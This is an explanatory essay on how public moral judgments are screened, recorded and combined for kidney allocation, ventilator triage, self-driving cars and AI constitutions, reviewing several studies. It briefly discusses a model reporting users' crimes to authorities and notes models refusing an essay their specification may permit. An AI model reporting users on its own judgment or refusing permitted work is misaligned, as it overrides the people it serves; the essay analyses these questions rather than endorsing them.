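All eight of these categories passed the test. The researchers cut the list to three because mentions dropped sharply, from 44 for general health to 18 for the next category. This cut removed dependents, such as small children, even though the people who mentioned them favoured counting them by more than three to one. Anyone who saw only the final list could easily conclude that the public thought a patient's children were irrelevant.

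The number of people who think of a feature is also a poor guide to whether it is acceptable. Nobody objected to attitude, meaning a patient's psychological state and mental preparation for surgery. Age drew more objections than any other feature in the table, so it would have been excluded first if the researchers had ruled out the features with the most objections.

The figure of 80 for age is also hard to interpret, because the instructions gave age as an example. Freedman and colleagues included an example to steer people towards specific facts about individual patients. They chose age because it had been a common answer in informal trials and already played some part in kidney policy, so they hoped it would not distort the results much.

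Freedman and colleagues also recognised that people can only list what comes to mind. Nine participants said that a criminal record should count, but the researchers thought that perhaps 30 would have agreed if asked directly. The same problem affects the features that people reject. The researchers report that most participants did not find race acceptable, but they give no count, and a participant who never mentioned race might have held either view.

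### What people overlook until someone asks

In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) tested how much open-ended answers miss. In June 2020, the team, which included three of the kidney researchers, asked 525 people in the UK to name up to five features that doctors should consider when there are too few ventilators, and five that would be morally wrong to consider. Later that year, another 505 people rated 30 features from −3 (should count strongly against giving a patient the ventilator) to +3 (should count strongly in favour).

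| Feature | Named as relevant | Named as wrong to consider | Average rating by the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 3% | Under 1% | +1.98 |
| Dependents | 36% | 7% | +1.06 |
| Age | 81% | 19% | +0.47 for being older |
| Race | 4% | 56% | +0.40 for being in a minority |
| Gender | 8% | 45% | +0.28 for being female |
| Criminal history | 5% | 5% | −0.03 for non-violent crime, −0.65 for violent crime |

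Hardly anyone suggested pregnancy, but 86% of the second group wanted it to count in a patient's favour. Keeping only the most popular suggestions, as in the kidney study, would have excluded one of the features people cared about most.

Age shows the opposite problem. Most people named it, again after seeing it as an example, and 64% of their explanations were about medical matters such as life expectancy and the chance of recovery. They seem to have used age as a proxy for these. When the second group could rate life expectancy separately, being older counted slightly in a patient's favour on average, and only 21% wanted it to count against the patient. Researchers who concluded from the first survey that people wanted to put younger patients first would probably have got the direction wrong.

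Categories can also hide disagreements. In the first survey, 24 people said criminal history should count and 28 said it should not, so the feature would have narrowly failed the kidney researchers' test. Chan and colleagues suspected that the two sides had different crimes in mind and split the feature in two. Violent crime then received the most negative average rating of all 30 features, while non-violent crime was rated almost neutral.

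The ratings for race give a good practical reason to screen features before combining answers. More than 75% of participants said that belonging to a minority race should count neither for nor against a patient. The average rating was still +0.40, because most of the others wanted it to count in favour. A program that averaged the ratings would give race almost as much weight as age, though most participants wanted it to have none.

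Ten people in the first survey refused to name any relevant feature, and five of them explained that picking one would be unfair or discriminatory. The kidney researchers' method cannot use this answer because it assumes that some features belong on the list.

### Germany's rule for self-driving cars

Germany's transport minister appointed a group of experts to write ethical rules for self-driving cars while visitors to the Moral Machine were choosing between men and women, fit people and large people, or doctors and homeless people. The group's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), prohibited most of these choices. In an unavoidable accident, a car may not distinguish between people by personal features, and the rule lists age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It does not list social status, but choosing a doctor over a homeless person is clearly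 a distinction based on personal features.

The commission agreed with the website's visitors that cars should put humans before animals, and it said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. But the visitors' strong preference for sparing the young would have no effect on a car that followed the commission's rules.

In the interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the Technical University of Munich asked commission member Christoph Lütge whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He replied that cars should not decide based on personal characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable. The commission makes a similar argument in its report, citing a ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments.

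The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving reasoned that a car may take account of how many people would be harmed because nobody knows beforehand who will be in an accident. If a program lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects people in general but harms a few whom nobody can identify in advance. But its members could not agree on whether a car may choose the option that kills the fewest people when several are already in danger.

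This reasoning clearly rules out gender, since a car that spares women puts men at greater risk. Age is a harder case because everyone who grows old was once young, so a rule that favoured the young might be in everyone's interest over a whole life. Chan and colleagues discuss the related "fair innings" argument, which holds that people who have not yet had a normal lifespan should get priority. The commission banned distinctions by age anyway.

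The German government adopted a plan in August 2017 to put the rules into effect, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. But the website's questions about age and gender still had some use. Without them, the website could not have shown how far a government would have to depart from public opinion, or at least from the opinion of the website's visitors.

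### Moderating the public constitution

Before the process began, Huang and colleagues wrote screening criteria based on existing guidelines for Polis, the voting website. Moderators then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or offensive, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand, which cut the 1,127 submissions to 275. Huang and colleagues do not report how many statements the moderators removed for each reason, which matters because some reasons are much more controversial than others.

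Removing duplicate statements is the least controversial kind of screening because people can still vote on the idea. However, a moderator has to judge whether two statements mean the same thing.

Moderators also removed statements that they thought a constitution could not put into practice. They cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, and "The AI should be up to date with all current events" because that would require more than a change to the constitution. These judgments were reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but such judgments can go out of date, since a model that can send emails could report a crime.

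The proposal about reporting crime also raises a moral question, because some people would welcome a chatbot that reports criminals and others would consider it a spy. Moderators removed the statement as impractical, so there was no vote to show how many participants held each view.

Moderators also applied the practical test unevenly. They kept the statement about learning from mistakes, although the model could not learn after training. They also kept "AI should be an ordained minister", which a constitution cannot bring about either, but voters rejected it.

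The rule against hateful or offensive statements is the only criterion that directly concerns moral content. It is meant both to spare participants from reading abuse and to keep hateful ideas out of the constitution. Moderators can achieve the first aim by rewording a statement politely, but the second requires them to judge which ideas are unacceptable. Huang and colleagues give no examples of statements removed under this rule, so it is hard to tell how strict the moderators were. They let people vote on at least one controversial proposal, that AI "should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), which failed because too few people agreed with it.

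Where possible, moderators rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users", which is clearer but narrower. If a user asks for help writing a sexually harassing message to a colleague, the original might well require the model to refuse, whereas the new version protects only the user. The final principle was narrower still, favouring the response that *users* are least likely to view as sexual harassment.

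### How a removed feature can return

When designers leave a feature off the list, its direct weight is zero. If they leave out race, the program must give the same score to two kidney patients who differ only in race, and anyone can check this by looking at the formula. But bias can return through other features that are related to race, as Freedman and colleagues warned.

Suppose a program often has to choose between one patient from group A and one from group B. It has no information about the groups and favors patients with no other major health problem. If two patients are equally healthy, it chooses at random. Suppose also that 80% of group A's patients are otherwise healthy, compared with 60% of group B's, perhaps because group B has had worse medical care.

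The patient from group A is the only healthy one in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases, and the patient from group B is the only healthy one in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. In the remaining 56%, each has an even chance. Group A's share of the kidneys is therefore

32% + (56% / 2) = 60%,

and group B's is 40%, although the program has never used group membership.

Whether this is unfair depends on why health should count. If healthier patients benefit more from a kidney, the difference may be acceptable. But if group B's poor health results from past discrimination, the program makes people suffer twice for that discrimination. The designers could stop using health, but most people who mentioned it in the kidney survey wanted it to count. They could at least record each patient's race separately and use it only to check the results. If they delete race from all their records to be fair, they will not be able to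 find this kind of bias.

Some proxies are close to the removed feature by definition. Chan and colleagues described a frail patient as one with an age-related loss of physical and mental function. A hospital that excluded age as a feature but used this definition of frailty would still consider age, though perhaps for a better reason.

### Why a removed statement may change nothing

A statement works differently because a language model learns from much more than its constitution. Suppose a user's employer is dumping chemicals in a river, and the user asks for a letter assuring the neighbours that the water is safe. During training, the model compares two answers. In both, it refuses to write the letter, but in one it also urges the user to report the dumping to the authorities.

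The public constitution has no principle about reporting crimes, but it has one that favours the most law-abiding response and another against allowing people to come to harm through inaction. If the training process samples either principle, the answer that recommends reporting will probably be preferred, and the model will become more likely to give such answers. The model's training text also includes many laws, news stories and advice columns in which people report crimes. Removing the statement therefore removed only one of several influences that encourage the model to recommend reporting.

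The two models Anthropic trained for the experiment provide a small example. The public constitution left out the unpopular statement "AI should have emotion", yet the model trained on it refused to tell a scary story by saying it did "not feel comfortable" providing one. This may be only a polite phrase, but it refers to a feeling. The model trained on Anthropic's own constitution used the same phrase about dogfighting, even though that constitution included a principle against implying that an AI has emotions.

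Leaving a feature out of a weighted model gives it no direct influence, but if a constitution doesn't address a behaviour, the behaviour depends on the model's other training. Designers who want to prevent a behaviour therefore have to write a principle against it, and even that may not prevent it. They also need evidence that the public wants the prohibition. Someone who votes against "The AI should report illegal activity" may want a ban on reporting, or may want the model to use its judgment.

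### The argument over filtering preferences

Philosophers argued about screening long before anyone applied it to AI. A theory that adds up everyone's preferences needs a rule for handling malicious ones. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi thought that antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism or envy, should not count at all.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting what he called external preferences, which are about what other people should get. Suppose Ann and Ben both need the same donated kidney, and Carl, who does not need one, wants Ben to have it because he dislikes Ann's race. If Carl's preference counts, two people support Ben's claim and only one supports Ann's. Ann then loses because of what Carl thinks of her, and the procedure no longer treats her as Ben's equal.

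This is a strong argument against counting racist preferences, but designers who applied it to every external preference would remove too much. Almost everything in these surveys is about other people. Participants in the kidney study chose between strangers, and their preference for light drinkers was as external as Carl's preference for Ben. Designers would have to remove only the preferences that deny someone equal standing, and people disagree about which ones do. Five participants in the ventilator survey thought preferring any kind of patient was discriminatory.

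Freedman and colleagues justify screening differently. People often show racial or gender biases that they themselves reject and would not want a machine to copy, so screening can help a system follow their considered views. The ventilator survey gives this some support, since 56% of participants named race as something that would be wrong to consider. But the argument works only where people reject the bias. It cannot justify Germany's ban on distinctions by age if most people think a car should spare the child. That ban has to rest on a claim about rights that holds whatever the majority thinks.

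The main objection to screening is that it can present the screener's values as the public's. The kidney researchers' cut to three features shows how easily this could happen. In the ventilator survey, 57% of people wanted dependents to count in a patient's favour. If a hospital adopted the three kidney features and a mother of four complained that it had ignored her children, the hospital could reply that the public had chosen the features. That would be misleading. The researchers removed dependents to shorten the list, not because the public had rejected them.

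Asking the public to do the screening does not fully answer this objection. Someone still has to write the question, choose the examples, sort the answers into categories and set the cut-off, and each of these decisions affected the results in the two patient surveys. Experts also have values and interests. Germany's commission included a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and voters had not elected any of its members to serve on it.

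The commission did, however, publish its members' names, its reasons and the question on which the members could not agree, so people who dislike its rules know whom to argue with and about what. Organisers of public input could likewise list every statement they remove and explain why. They could also let people vote on proposals that are not yet feasible. If Huang and colleagues had let people vote on the statement about reporting crimes, AI companies would now have some evidence of whether Americans want a model to contact the police when it can send emails.

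## Numbers and sentences as units of moral input

Once organisers have decided what to exclude, they need a way to record how much each remaining consideration matters. The kidney researchers turned each consideration into a number, and the public constitution team turned each into a sentence. This choice affects what people can tell a machine and how much someone else has to fill in.

### One judgment written both ways

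Suppose a woman learns that she has cancer and that evening asks a chatbot, "Am I going to be all right?" About 40% of people with her diagnosis die within five years. The chatbot could give her that figure. It could say that the illness is serious but most people survive it, and offer the figures if she wants them. Or it could tell her that she will be fine.

Suppose also that a survey has produced weights of 3 for honesty and 2 for kindness, and that someone scores each answer on both features from −2 to 2.

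| Answer | Honesty | Kindness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the figure | 2 | −1 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Says it is serious, offers the figures | 1 | 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Says she will be fine | −2 | 2 | −6 + 4 = −2 |

The second answer wins. The weights express a priority, honesty over kindness, and an exact trade-off, in which two points of honesty are worth three of kindness. But the result also depends on the scores. Someone who thinks holding back the figure is mildly deceptive might give the second answer −1 for honesty. Its total would then fall to 1, and the blunt answer would win under the same weights.

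Context is harder to include. If the woman had asked for the survival rate, there would be a much stronger case for giving it. The designers could add a feature for whether the patient asked, but it would have the same value for all three answers, so it would add the same amount to each total and leave the order unchanged. They would need a weight for a combination of features, so that honesty counts for more when the patient has asked. Ten features form 45 pairs, and some exceptions depend on three or more features.

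The number 3 also doesn't show why honesty matters. The woman may need the truth to choose a treatment, or lying to her may be wrong even if nothing depends on it. Either reason could produce the same weight, but they lead to different advice about a patient who has no decisions left to make.

A written principle can include the context, the exception and the reason: "Tell worried patients the truth gently, but leave out frightening statistics unless they ask, because they should decide how much they want to know." However, it does not specify how much weight honesty has relative to kindness, so it leaves open how vague a chatbot may be to spare a patient's feelings. It also does not settle whether "Am I going to be all right?" counts as asking for statistics. The reason helps a little, since it suggests that the chatbot should find out what the patient wants to know.

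### Whether people repeat their choices

Researchers usually estimate weights after asking each person each question once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people would answer the same way on another day. The team, which included three of the kidney researchers, asked online participants to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions of 60 questions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, rearranged on the screen to make them harder to recognise. The researchers intended three of these pairs to be easy and three hard.

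They ran the experiment twice and analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 participants in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. They defined stability as how often a person made their own more common choice. Someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable. In the larger study, average stability was at least 99% for each easy pair and between 86% and 88% for the hard ones. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

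These percentages make people look more consistent than they are, because the measure cannot fall below 50%. Participants in the larger study saw each pair up to 20 times, and someone who flipped a coin every time would score about 59% on average. The published averages and spreads imply that two answers from the same person to the same hard pair would differ about one time in five.

The researchers estimated each participant's own feature weights and found that people wavered more when those weights gave the two patients similar scores. The number of differences between the patients does not explain the wavering, since the patients in one easy pair differed in all five features. Haste does not seem to be the cause either. On one hard pair, participants spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others.

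This complicates estimating weights, because close calls reveal the most about how someone trades one feature against another, and people's answers to them are the least reliable. A choice reveals little when one patient is better in every respect. Wavering over close calls is still consistent with a model based on weights. The Bradley–Terry model predicts it, because two patients with nearly equal scores should each be chosen about half the time.

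Day-to-day changes in the weights themselves would be more damaging. To test for such changes, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and measured how often two models would choose the same patient across all possible pairs of patients. For comparison, they did the same with simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without mistakes. The table shows the results for random forests, a kind of model that can represent thresholds and combinations of features.

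| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Same person, two sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Fixed rule, two sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Even the models of the fixed rule sometimes disagreed, because one session contains too few choices to recover the rule exactly. The models of real people disagreed more, which the researchers took as evidence that participants change how they decide. But a person with fixed weights who sometimes answers at random would also produce models that disagree, so simulated participants who made occasional mistakes would have been a better comparison.

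The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about 6 percentage points more than they agreed with strangers. The true difference is probably larger, because the comparison between strangers used models built from all of each person's sessions, while the comparison of people with themselves used models built from one session each, which were less accurate.

Boerstler and colleagues accept that a single survey may be enough when the stakes are low or the answers are clear, but they argue against basing kidney allocation policy on a survey without checking whether people change their answers. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes questioning people repeatedly over time, so that an allocation system is more likely to follow their deeply held views. However, some participants may waver because they think both patients have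 an equal claim. Repeated questioning cannot give them a preference, even though the choice still matters to the patients.

### How people explain their choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about how they decide. The interviewees imagined they were community members of a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features should count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their thinking. Two of the pairs came from the earlier experiment, where people had often changed their answers. Finally, they rated how well five descriptions of decision-making matched their own.

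Many thought their decisions were best described as giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights. When the interviewers asked for the weights, people could say which features mattered more but not give precise numbers. Their explanations often did not fit the description either. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise adjusted a feature before considering it. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Four gave weight to time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, which the interviewers had told them was the average life expectancy on dialysis. Two thought a patient's children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

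Keswani and colleagues conclude that these habits break two assumptions of simple weighted models: that each feature's weight is independent of the other features, and that the weighted features can be added together. Designers can fix some of the problems by recording dependents as yes or no and by giving a separate weight to the combination of dependents and a young patient.

Rules about the difference between two patients are harder to fix. One interviewee put years of life gained first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means a difference of five years or less, and consider three patients:

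- Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
- Patient B would gain 15 years and has one dependent.
- Patient C would gain 10 years and has two dependents.

B beats A, because they would gain a similar number of years and B has a dependent. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because A would gain ten more years. No set of scores can reproduce these three choices, since B's score would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's. Adding features or weights would not help as long as the model gives each patient a single score.

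It is debatable whether a machine should copy such a rule, and the interviewee might well revise it after seeing where it leads. Four of the 20 people changed their opinions during the interviews. One had said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six people were unsure of their judgments. The interviews are more direct evidence against fixed weights than the disagreement between session models is, because the interviewers heard people change their minds and explain why.

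Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each habit is, and people's explanations may not match how they decide. Additive weights could still predict most choices, just as three weights reproduced the eight kidney scores quite well. But if a hospital used the weights to explain a decision, many of the people it consulted might not recognise the reasons as their own.

### Statements that everyone can agree with

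Written principles avoid the arithmetic, but Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the ones people agree on may be too vague to guide a model. One of their examples is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." They say the public constitution project identified these statements as shared values: AI should always do the right thing, AI should be fun, and AI should not give advice. They object that some of these are aspirations and others are policies, and that two people who vote for the same statement may have different values in mind.

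That principle would be little help with the woman who has cancer, because each of the three answers has a merit. The first is frank, the second tactful and the third comforting. People who disagree about which answer is best could all support the principle. This is a weakness of searching for agreement across groups, since a vague statement can win votes from people who would reject any specific version of it.

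Even "honesty" can mean several things. Klingefjord and colleagues, who use value cards as a third kind of unit, write three cards for it. The first is about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, the second about noticing how one's words could be misunderstood, and the third about speaking from the heart even when it is hard. Someone with the first value might want the chatbot to explain how uncertain a survival rate is for one person, while someone with the second might care more about whether the woman hears "serious" as "hopeless".

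In another example, a parent asks for help because their child does not want to take Ritalin. Klingefjord and colleagues had Claude 2.1 choose the most relevant principle from its constitution as the conversation went on. It chose one principle against appearing to have medical expertise and another in favour of "life, liberty, and personal security". The second could support almost any reply. These principles were Anthropic's own, so vagueness is not limited to public input. However, this is a single conversation, and the researchers who chose it were proposing an alternative.

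Klingefjord and colleagues concede that vague principles might work. A model may already understand in detail what makes an answer good, and a word like "wise" might be enough to make it use that understanding. But then nobody could inspect the values that guide the model, and the public would not have chosen them.

### Testing a long specification

Companies can write longer and more precise documents, as OpenAI did with its Model Spec. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested it for conflicts and gaps. Several of the researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but they said no other detailed specification was public at the time.

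The researchers started with more than 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests in which the two values conflicted, such as a request for a one-paragraph promise, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve a company's computing costs. In some versions, the user strongly favoured one of the values. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value, from 0 for answers that strongly opposed it to 6 for answers that strongly favoured it. The researchers counted a request as high-disagreement if the standard deviation of the scores was at least 1.5, which means at least two answers were three or more points apart.

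Next, three language models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The researchers flagged an answer if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for samples of 1,000 requests.

| Requests sampled | All five answers passed | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
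| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

In the last row, all five answers passed in 17.9% of cases, even though at least two of them were far apart. The Spec, as the judges read it, therefore allowed very different answers to the same request. For example, when one user wanted to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but all five answers passed.

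When the judges flagged all five answers, it may have been impossible to follow every instruction. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for information that could be dangerous but also have a legitimate use in research. Helping may break a safety rule, but refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions.

These figures do not measure how often ordinary users run into a conflict, because the researchers designed the requests to cause trouble and then selected the most divisive ones. Five flagged answers may also mean that five models broke a clear rule. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues saw this as a tension between being accurate and presenting any point of view, but the models may just have refused a request that the Spec allows.

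The judges also disagreed with each other. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. Their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.42 out of 1. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. The judge o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate.

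The woman's survival rate raises the same question of whether it is dishonest to leave out an important fact. With weights, whoever scores the honesty of each reply has to answer this question, whereas with a written rule, each model answers it when interpreting the rule, and two models may answer differently. Their disagreement is useful because it shows where the Spec needs a definition or an example. A weighted formula doesn't reveal such gaps, because it produces a total for every case, including cases its designers never considered.

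### Principles drawn from people's reasons

Another way to make principles more precise is to ask people why they prefer one answer to another. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) does this with Grounded Constitutional AI. The method extends Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model infers the principles behind people's choices between answers.

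Bell and colleagues argue that a choice alone has too many possible explanations. In their example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely say that they do not understand, and the person judging them prefers the longer one. The person wrote that the shorter reply was a little snarky and that asking the user to rephrase "in English" seemed dismissive. From the choice alone, a model might infer instead that people like detail.

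The method first uses a language model to rewrite people's reasons as general principles. Software then groups similar principles, and a language model summarises the central ones in each group. Finally, the researchers score each summary by how well it predicts people's choices in the cases where it is relevant. Rare but serious harms seldom come up when people compare everyday answers, so the researchers took principles about them from a different dataset, in which people described in general terms how AI should behave. That dataset had no choices to predict, so they ranked the groups by how similar the statements within each group were. The final constitution has five principles from each source.

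The researchers compared the new list with ten principles they had produced by the older method, which used only people's choices. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. But when another 50 people rated principles one at a time, they showed little preference for either set, and rated the older method's principles slightly higher for fairness.

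The two lists suggest why. The older method's principles are nearly all about style, such as being detailed, clear and polite. Each is reasonable alone, and only someone who reads the whole list will notice that it never mentions bias or harm. This is a good reason to show people the complete constitution before adopting it, and not only ask them to vote on separate statements.

The comparison does not show that collecting reasons made the difference, because the new list also drew on the general statements about AI. Those statements mentioned safety about four times as often as the reasons did, and fairness about 16 times as often. All 70 comments that valued safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new list. To isolate the effect of reasons, the researchers would have to leave out the general statements or give them to both methods.

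Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each list. The two models did almost equally well on tests of knowledge and social bias. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the new model's answers and 37% of the other's. Here too, the general statements may have caused the improvement.

The new constitution still would not settle how to answer the woman with cancer. One principle calls for factual and accurate information and another for friendly, kind and respectful interaction, but neither has priority. The method uses people's reasons to write the principles but omits those reasons from the final text, although they could have helped a model decide between the two. The participants who commented never saw the final wording, so Bell and colleagues describe the constitution as only a candidate that the people affected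 should discuss and ratify.

### Tasks that suit each unit

Weights are most useful when people can agree on how to measure the features but disagree about their importance. A kidney exchange is a good example because it has to choose someone and should treat similar patients alike. It can also ask the same people about close calls on several days and measure how much their answers vary. If many people want the same exceptions, the designers can add rules that apply first and use weights only when the rules do not decide. This is one of the combinations that Keswani and colleagues suggest.

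Sentences are more useful than numbers for a general chatbot, and wherever exceptions and reasons matter more than an exact trade-off. They also suit absolute prohibitions, such as a rule against ever lying to a patient, because if honesty is only given a weight, a large enough advantage on other features can always outweigh a lie.

Many tasks need both numbers and sentences. A company that wanted the public to decide how a chatbot should talk to worried patients could ask people to write a principle and give their reasons. It could then ask them to choose among the woman's three answers, and repeat the question a week later. If people who voted for honesty kept choosing the answer that holds back the figure, the company would know the principle needed an exception and could ask them to write it.

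## Combining many people's judgments into one standard

A kidney exchange or a chatbot needs one standard, however many people its designers consult. Researchers have combined conflicting judgments in at least four ways. The kidney researchers pooled everyone's choices in one statistical model. A team using the Moral Machine data estimated weights for each visitor and averaged them. Another team built a model of each participant in a food charity and used the models to cast votes on the participants' behalf. Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus, which favours statements that opposing groups both support.

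### One electorate, four procedures

Suppose a city asks 800 drivers and 200 cyclists whether they agree with two rules for self-driving cars. The first is that the cars should keep up with the traffic around them, and 95% of the drivers and 50% of the cyclists agree. The second is that the cars should never break the speed limit, and 75% of each group agree. In total, 860 people support keeping up and 750 support obeying the limit. The rules conflict whenever the other traffic is speeding, so the city has to decide which takes priority.

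To pool choices, the city would ask everyone to pick one rule. Suppose people who agree with only one rule pick that rule, and everybody else splits evenly. Keeping up has 110 more supporters, so it wins 555 to 445. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores keeping up at 1 and obeying the limit at 445/555, or about 0.80.

The city could average weights by giving each person a weight of 1 for a rule they agree with and 0 for a rule they don't. The averages would be 0.86 for keeping up and 0.75 for obeying the limit. If the city instead built a model of each person and had the models vote, the result would again be 555 to 445.

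Group-aware consensus multiplies the rates of agreement in the two groups. Keeping up scores 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, and obeying the speed limit scores 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Obeying the limit therefore wins, although 110 fewer people support it.

Only group-aware consensus depends on which group each person belongs to. The other procedures can still produce different results when there are more than two options, when some people feel more strongly than others, or when some people answer more questions. Pooling gives each answer equal weight, so people who answer more questions have more influence. This made no difference in the kidney study, where everyone answered 28 questions. But if researchers pooled the Moral Machine data, a visitor who judged 130 dilemmas would count ten times as much as one who judged 13, whereas averaging would give every visitor's weights the same influence.

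### A set of weights for every voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine. They described each outcome of a crash by 23 features, mostly counts of the different types of victim. They then estimated a separate list of 23 weights for each voter. If β<sub>i</sub> is voter *i*'s list of weights and *x* is an outcome's list of features, the outcome's typical value to that voter is

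β<sub>i</sub> · *x*,

which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. People do not always choose the outcome they usually value more, so the model adds random noise. The probability that voter *i* chooses outcome *x* over outcome *z* is

P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(β<sub>i</sub> · (*x* − *z*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%, and if *x* is worth one point more, it is 84%. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry.

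A car about to crash has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights in advance:

β̄ = (β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>N</sub>) / *N*.

The car calculates β̄ · *x* for each available outcome and picks the outcome with the highest value. The researchers intended this only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and that the law does not settle.

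They also wanted a voting rule, and there are many. Under plurality, the option with the most first-place votes wins. The Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Copeland's rule scores each option by how many others it beats in one-to-one majority votes. These rules can produce different winners from the same ballots.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that with the averaged model, the choice of voting rule does not matter as long as the rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Under any such rule, the option with the highest value of β̄ · *x* will win or tie for first place.

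They also proved that under Borda or Copeland, removing losing options from the averaged model does not change the winner, although it can with real ballots. In one of their examples, half of the voters rank five options X, U, V, Y, W and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. With four points for first place and none for last, X beats Y by 6 to 5. If U and V become unavailable, Y beats X by 3 to 2. A car that faces different options in every emergency could make very inconsistent choices under this rule.

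The theorems apply to the averaged model, not to the voters themselves, so they are less reassuring than they sound. Averaging replaces 1.3 million people with an imaginary population whose members share one set of weights and differ only by chance. Voting rules conflict mainly when people have systematically different views, and averaging has already removed those differences. The important moral decision is therefore the choice to average, since the vote that follows is close to a formality. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) found that other ways of defining the better option, including as the one a majority prefers, lead to the same choice under this method.

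To see how much averaging distorted the result, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with a Borda count based on a sample of the individual models. The two picked the same winner in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This is good evidence that averaging loses little on typical dilemmas, but the test compares models with other models, not people.

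The individual models were probably rough, since the researchers had only about 14 answers per voter to estimate 23 weights. They expected many of the errors to cancel out when they averaged the models. In a simulation with ten features, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100.

### Whether averaging silences minorities

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton asked how often a minority gets its way under this method. They imagined two groups whose members all share their group's weights, and looked only at dilemmas on which the groups disagree. They treated each group's weights as a direction in space, with the angle between the two directions measuring how often the groups disagree.

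If the drivers and cyclists disagree about half of all dilemmas, their directions are 90 degrees apart. With 80% of the weight on the drivers' direction and 20% on the cyclists', the average is about 14 degrees from the drivers' direction. The cyclists therefore win 14/90, or about 16%, of the disputes, although they are 20% of the population. If the groups disagree about five dilemmas in six, their directions are 150 degrees apart, the average is about 9 degrees from the drivers' direction, and the cyclists win 6% of the disputes. The minority wins a smaller share of disputes the more its views differ from the majority's, because opposing weights cancel and the majority has more weight left over.

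The result is worse for the minority if people exaggerate. Cyclists might overstate their views to pull the average towards them, but drivers can do the same in the other direction, and the larger group can always cancel out the smaller one. Feffer and colleagues proved that if the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Sometimes no such point exists, especially when the groups are similar in size and have nearly opposite views.

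Visitors to a viral website had little reason to plan like this, and they could not enter weights directly, as the model assumes people can. The people who run and supply a food charity have more to gain from such planning. The model also assumes that everyone in a group agrees and that every direction of disagreement is equally common. But the minority's 16% or 6% holds even if everyone is honest.

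Averaging protects minorities compared with holding a separate majority vote on each dilemma. If the city held such votes and every driver voted the same way, the cyclists would win no disputes. Feffer and colleagues also consider taking the median of each weight instead of the average. This removes the incentive to exaggerate in their model but gives the majority every dispute even when everyone is honest.

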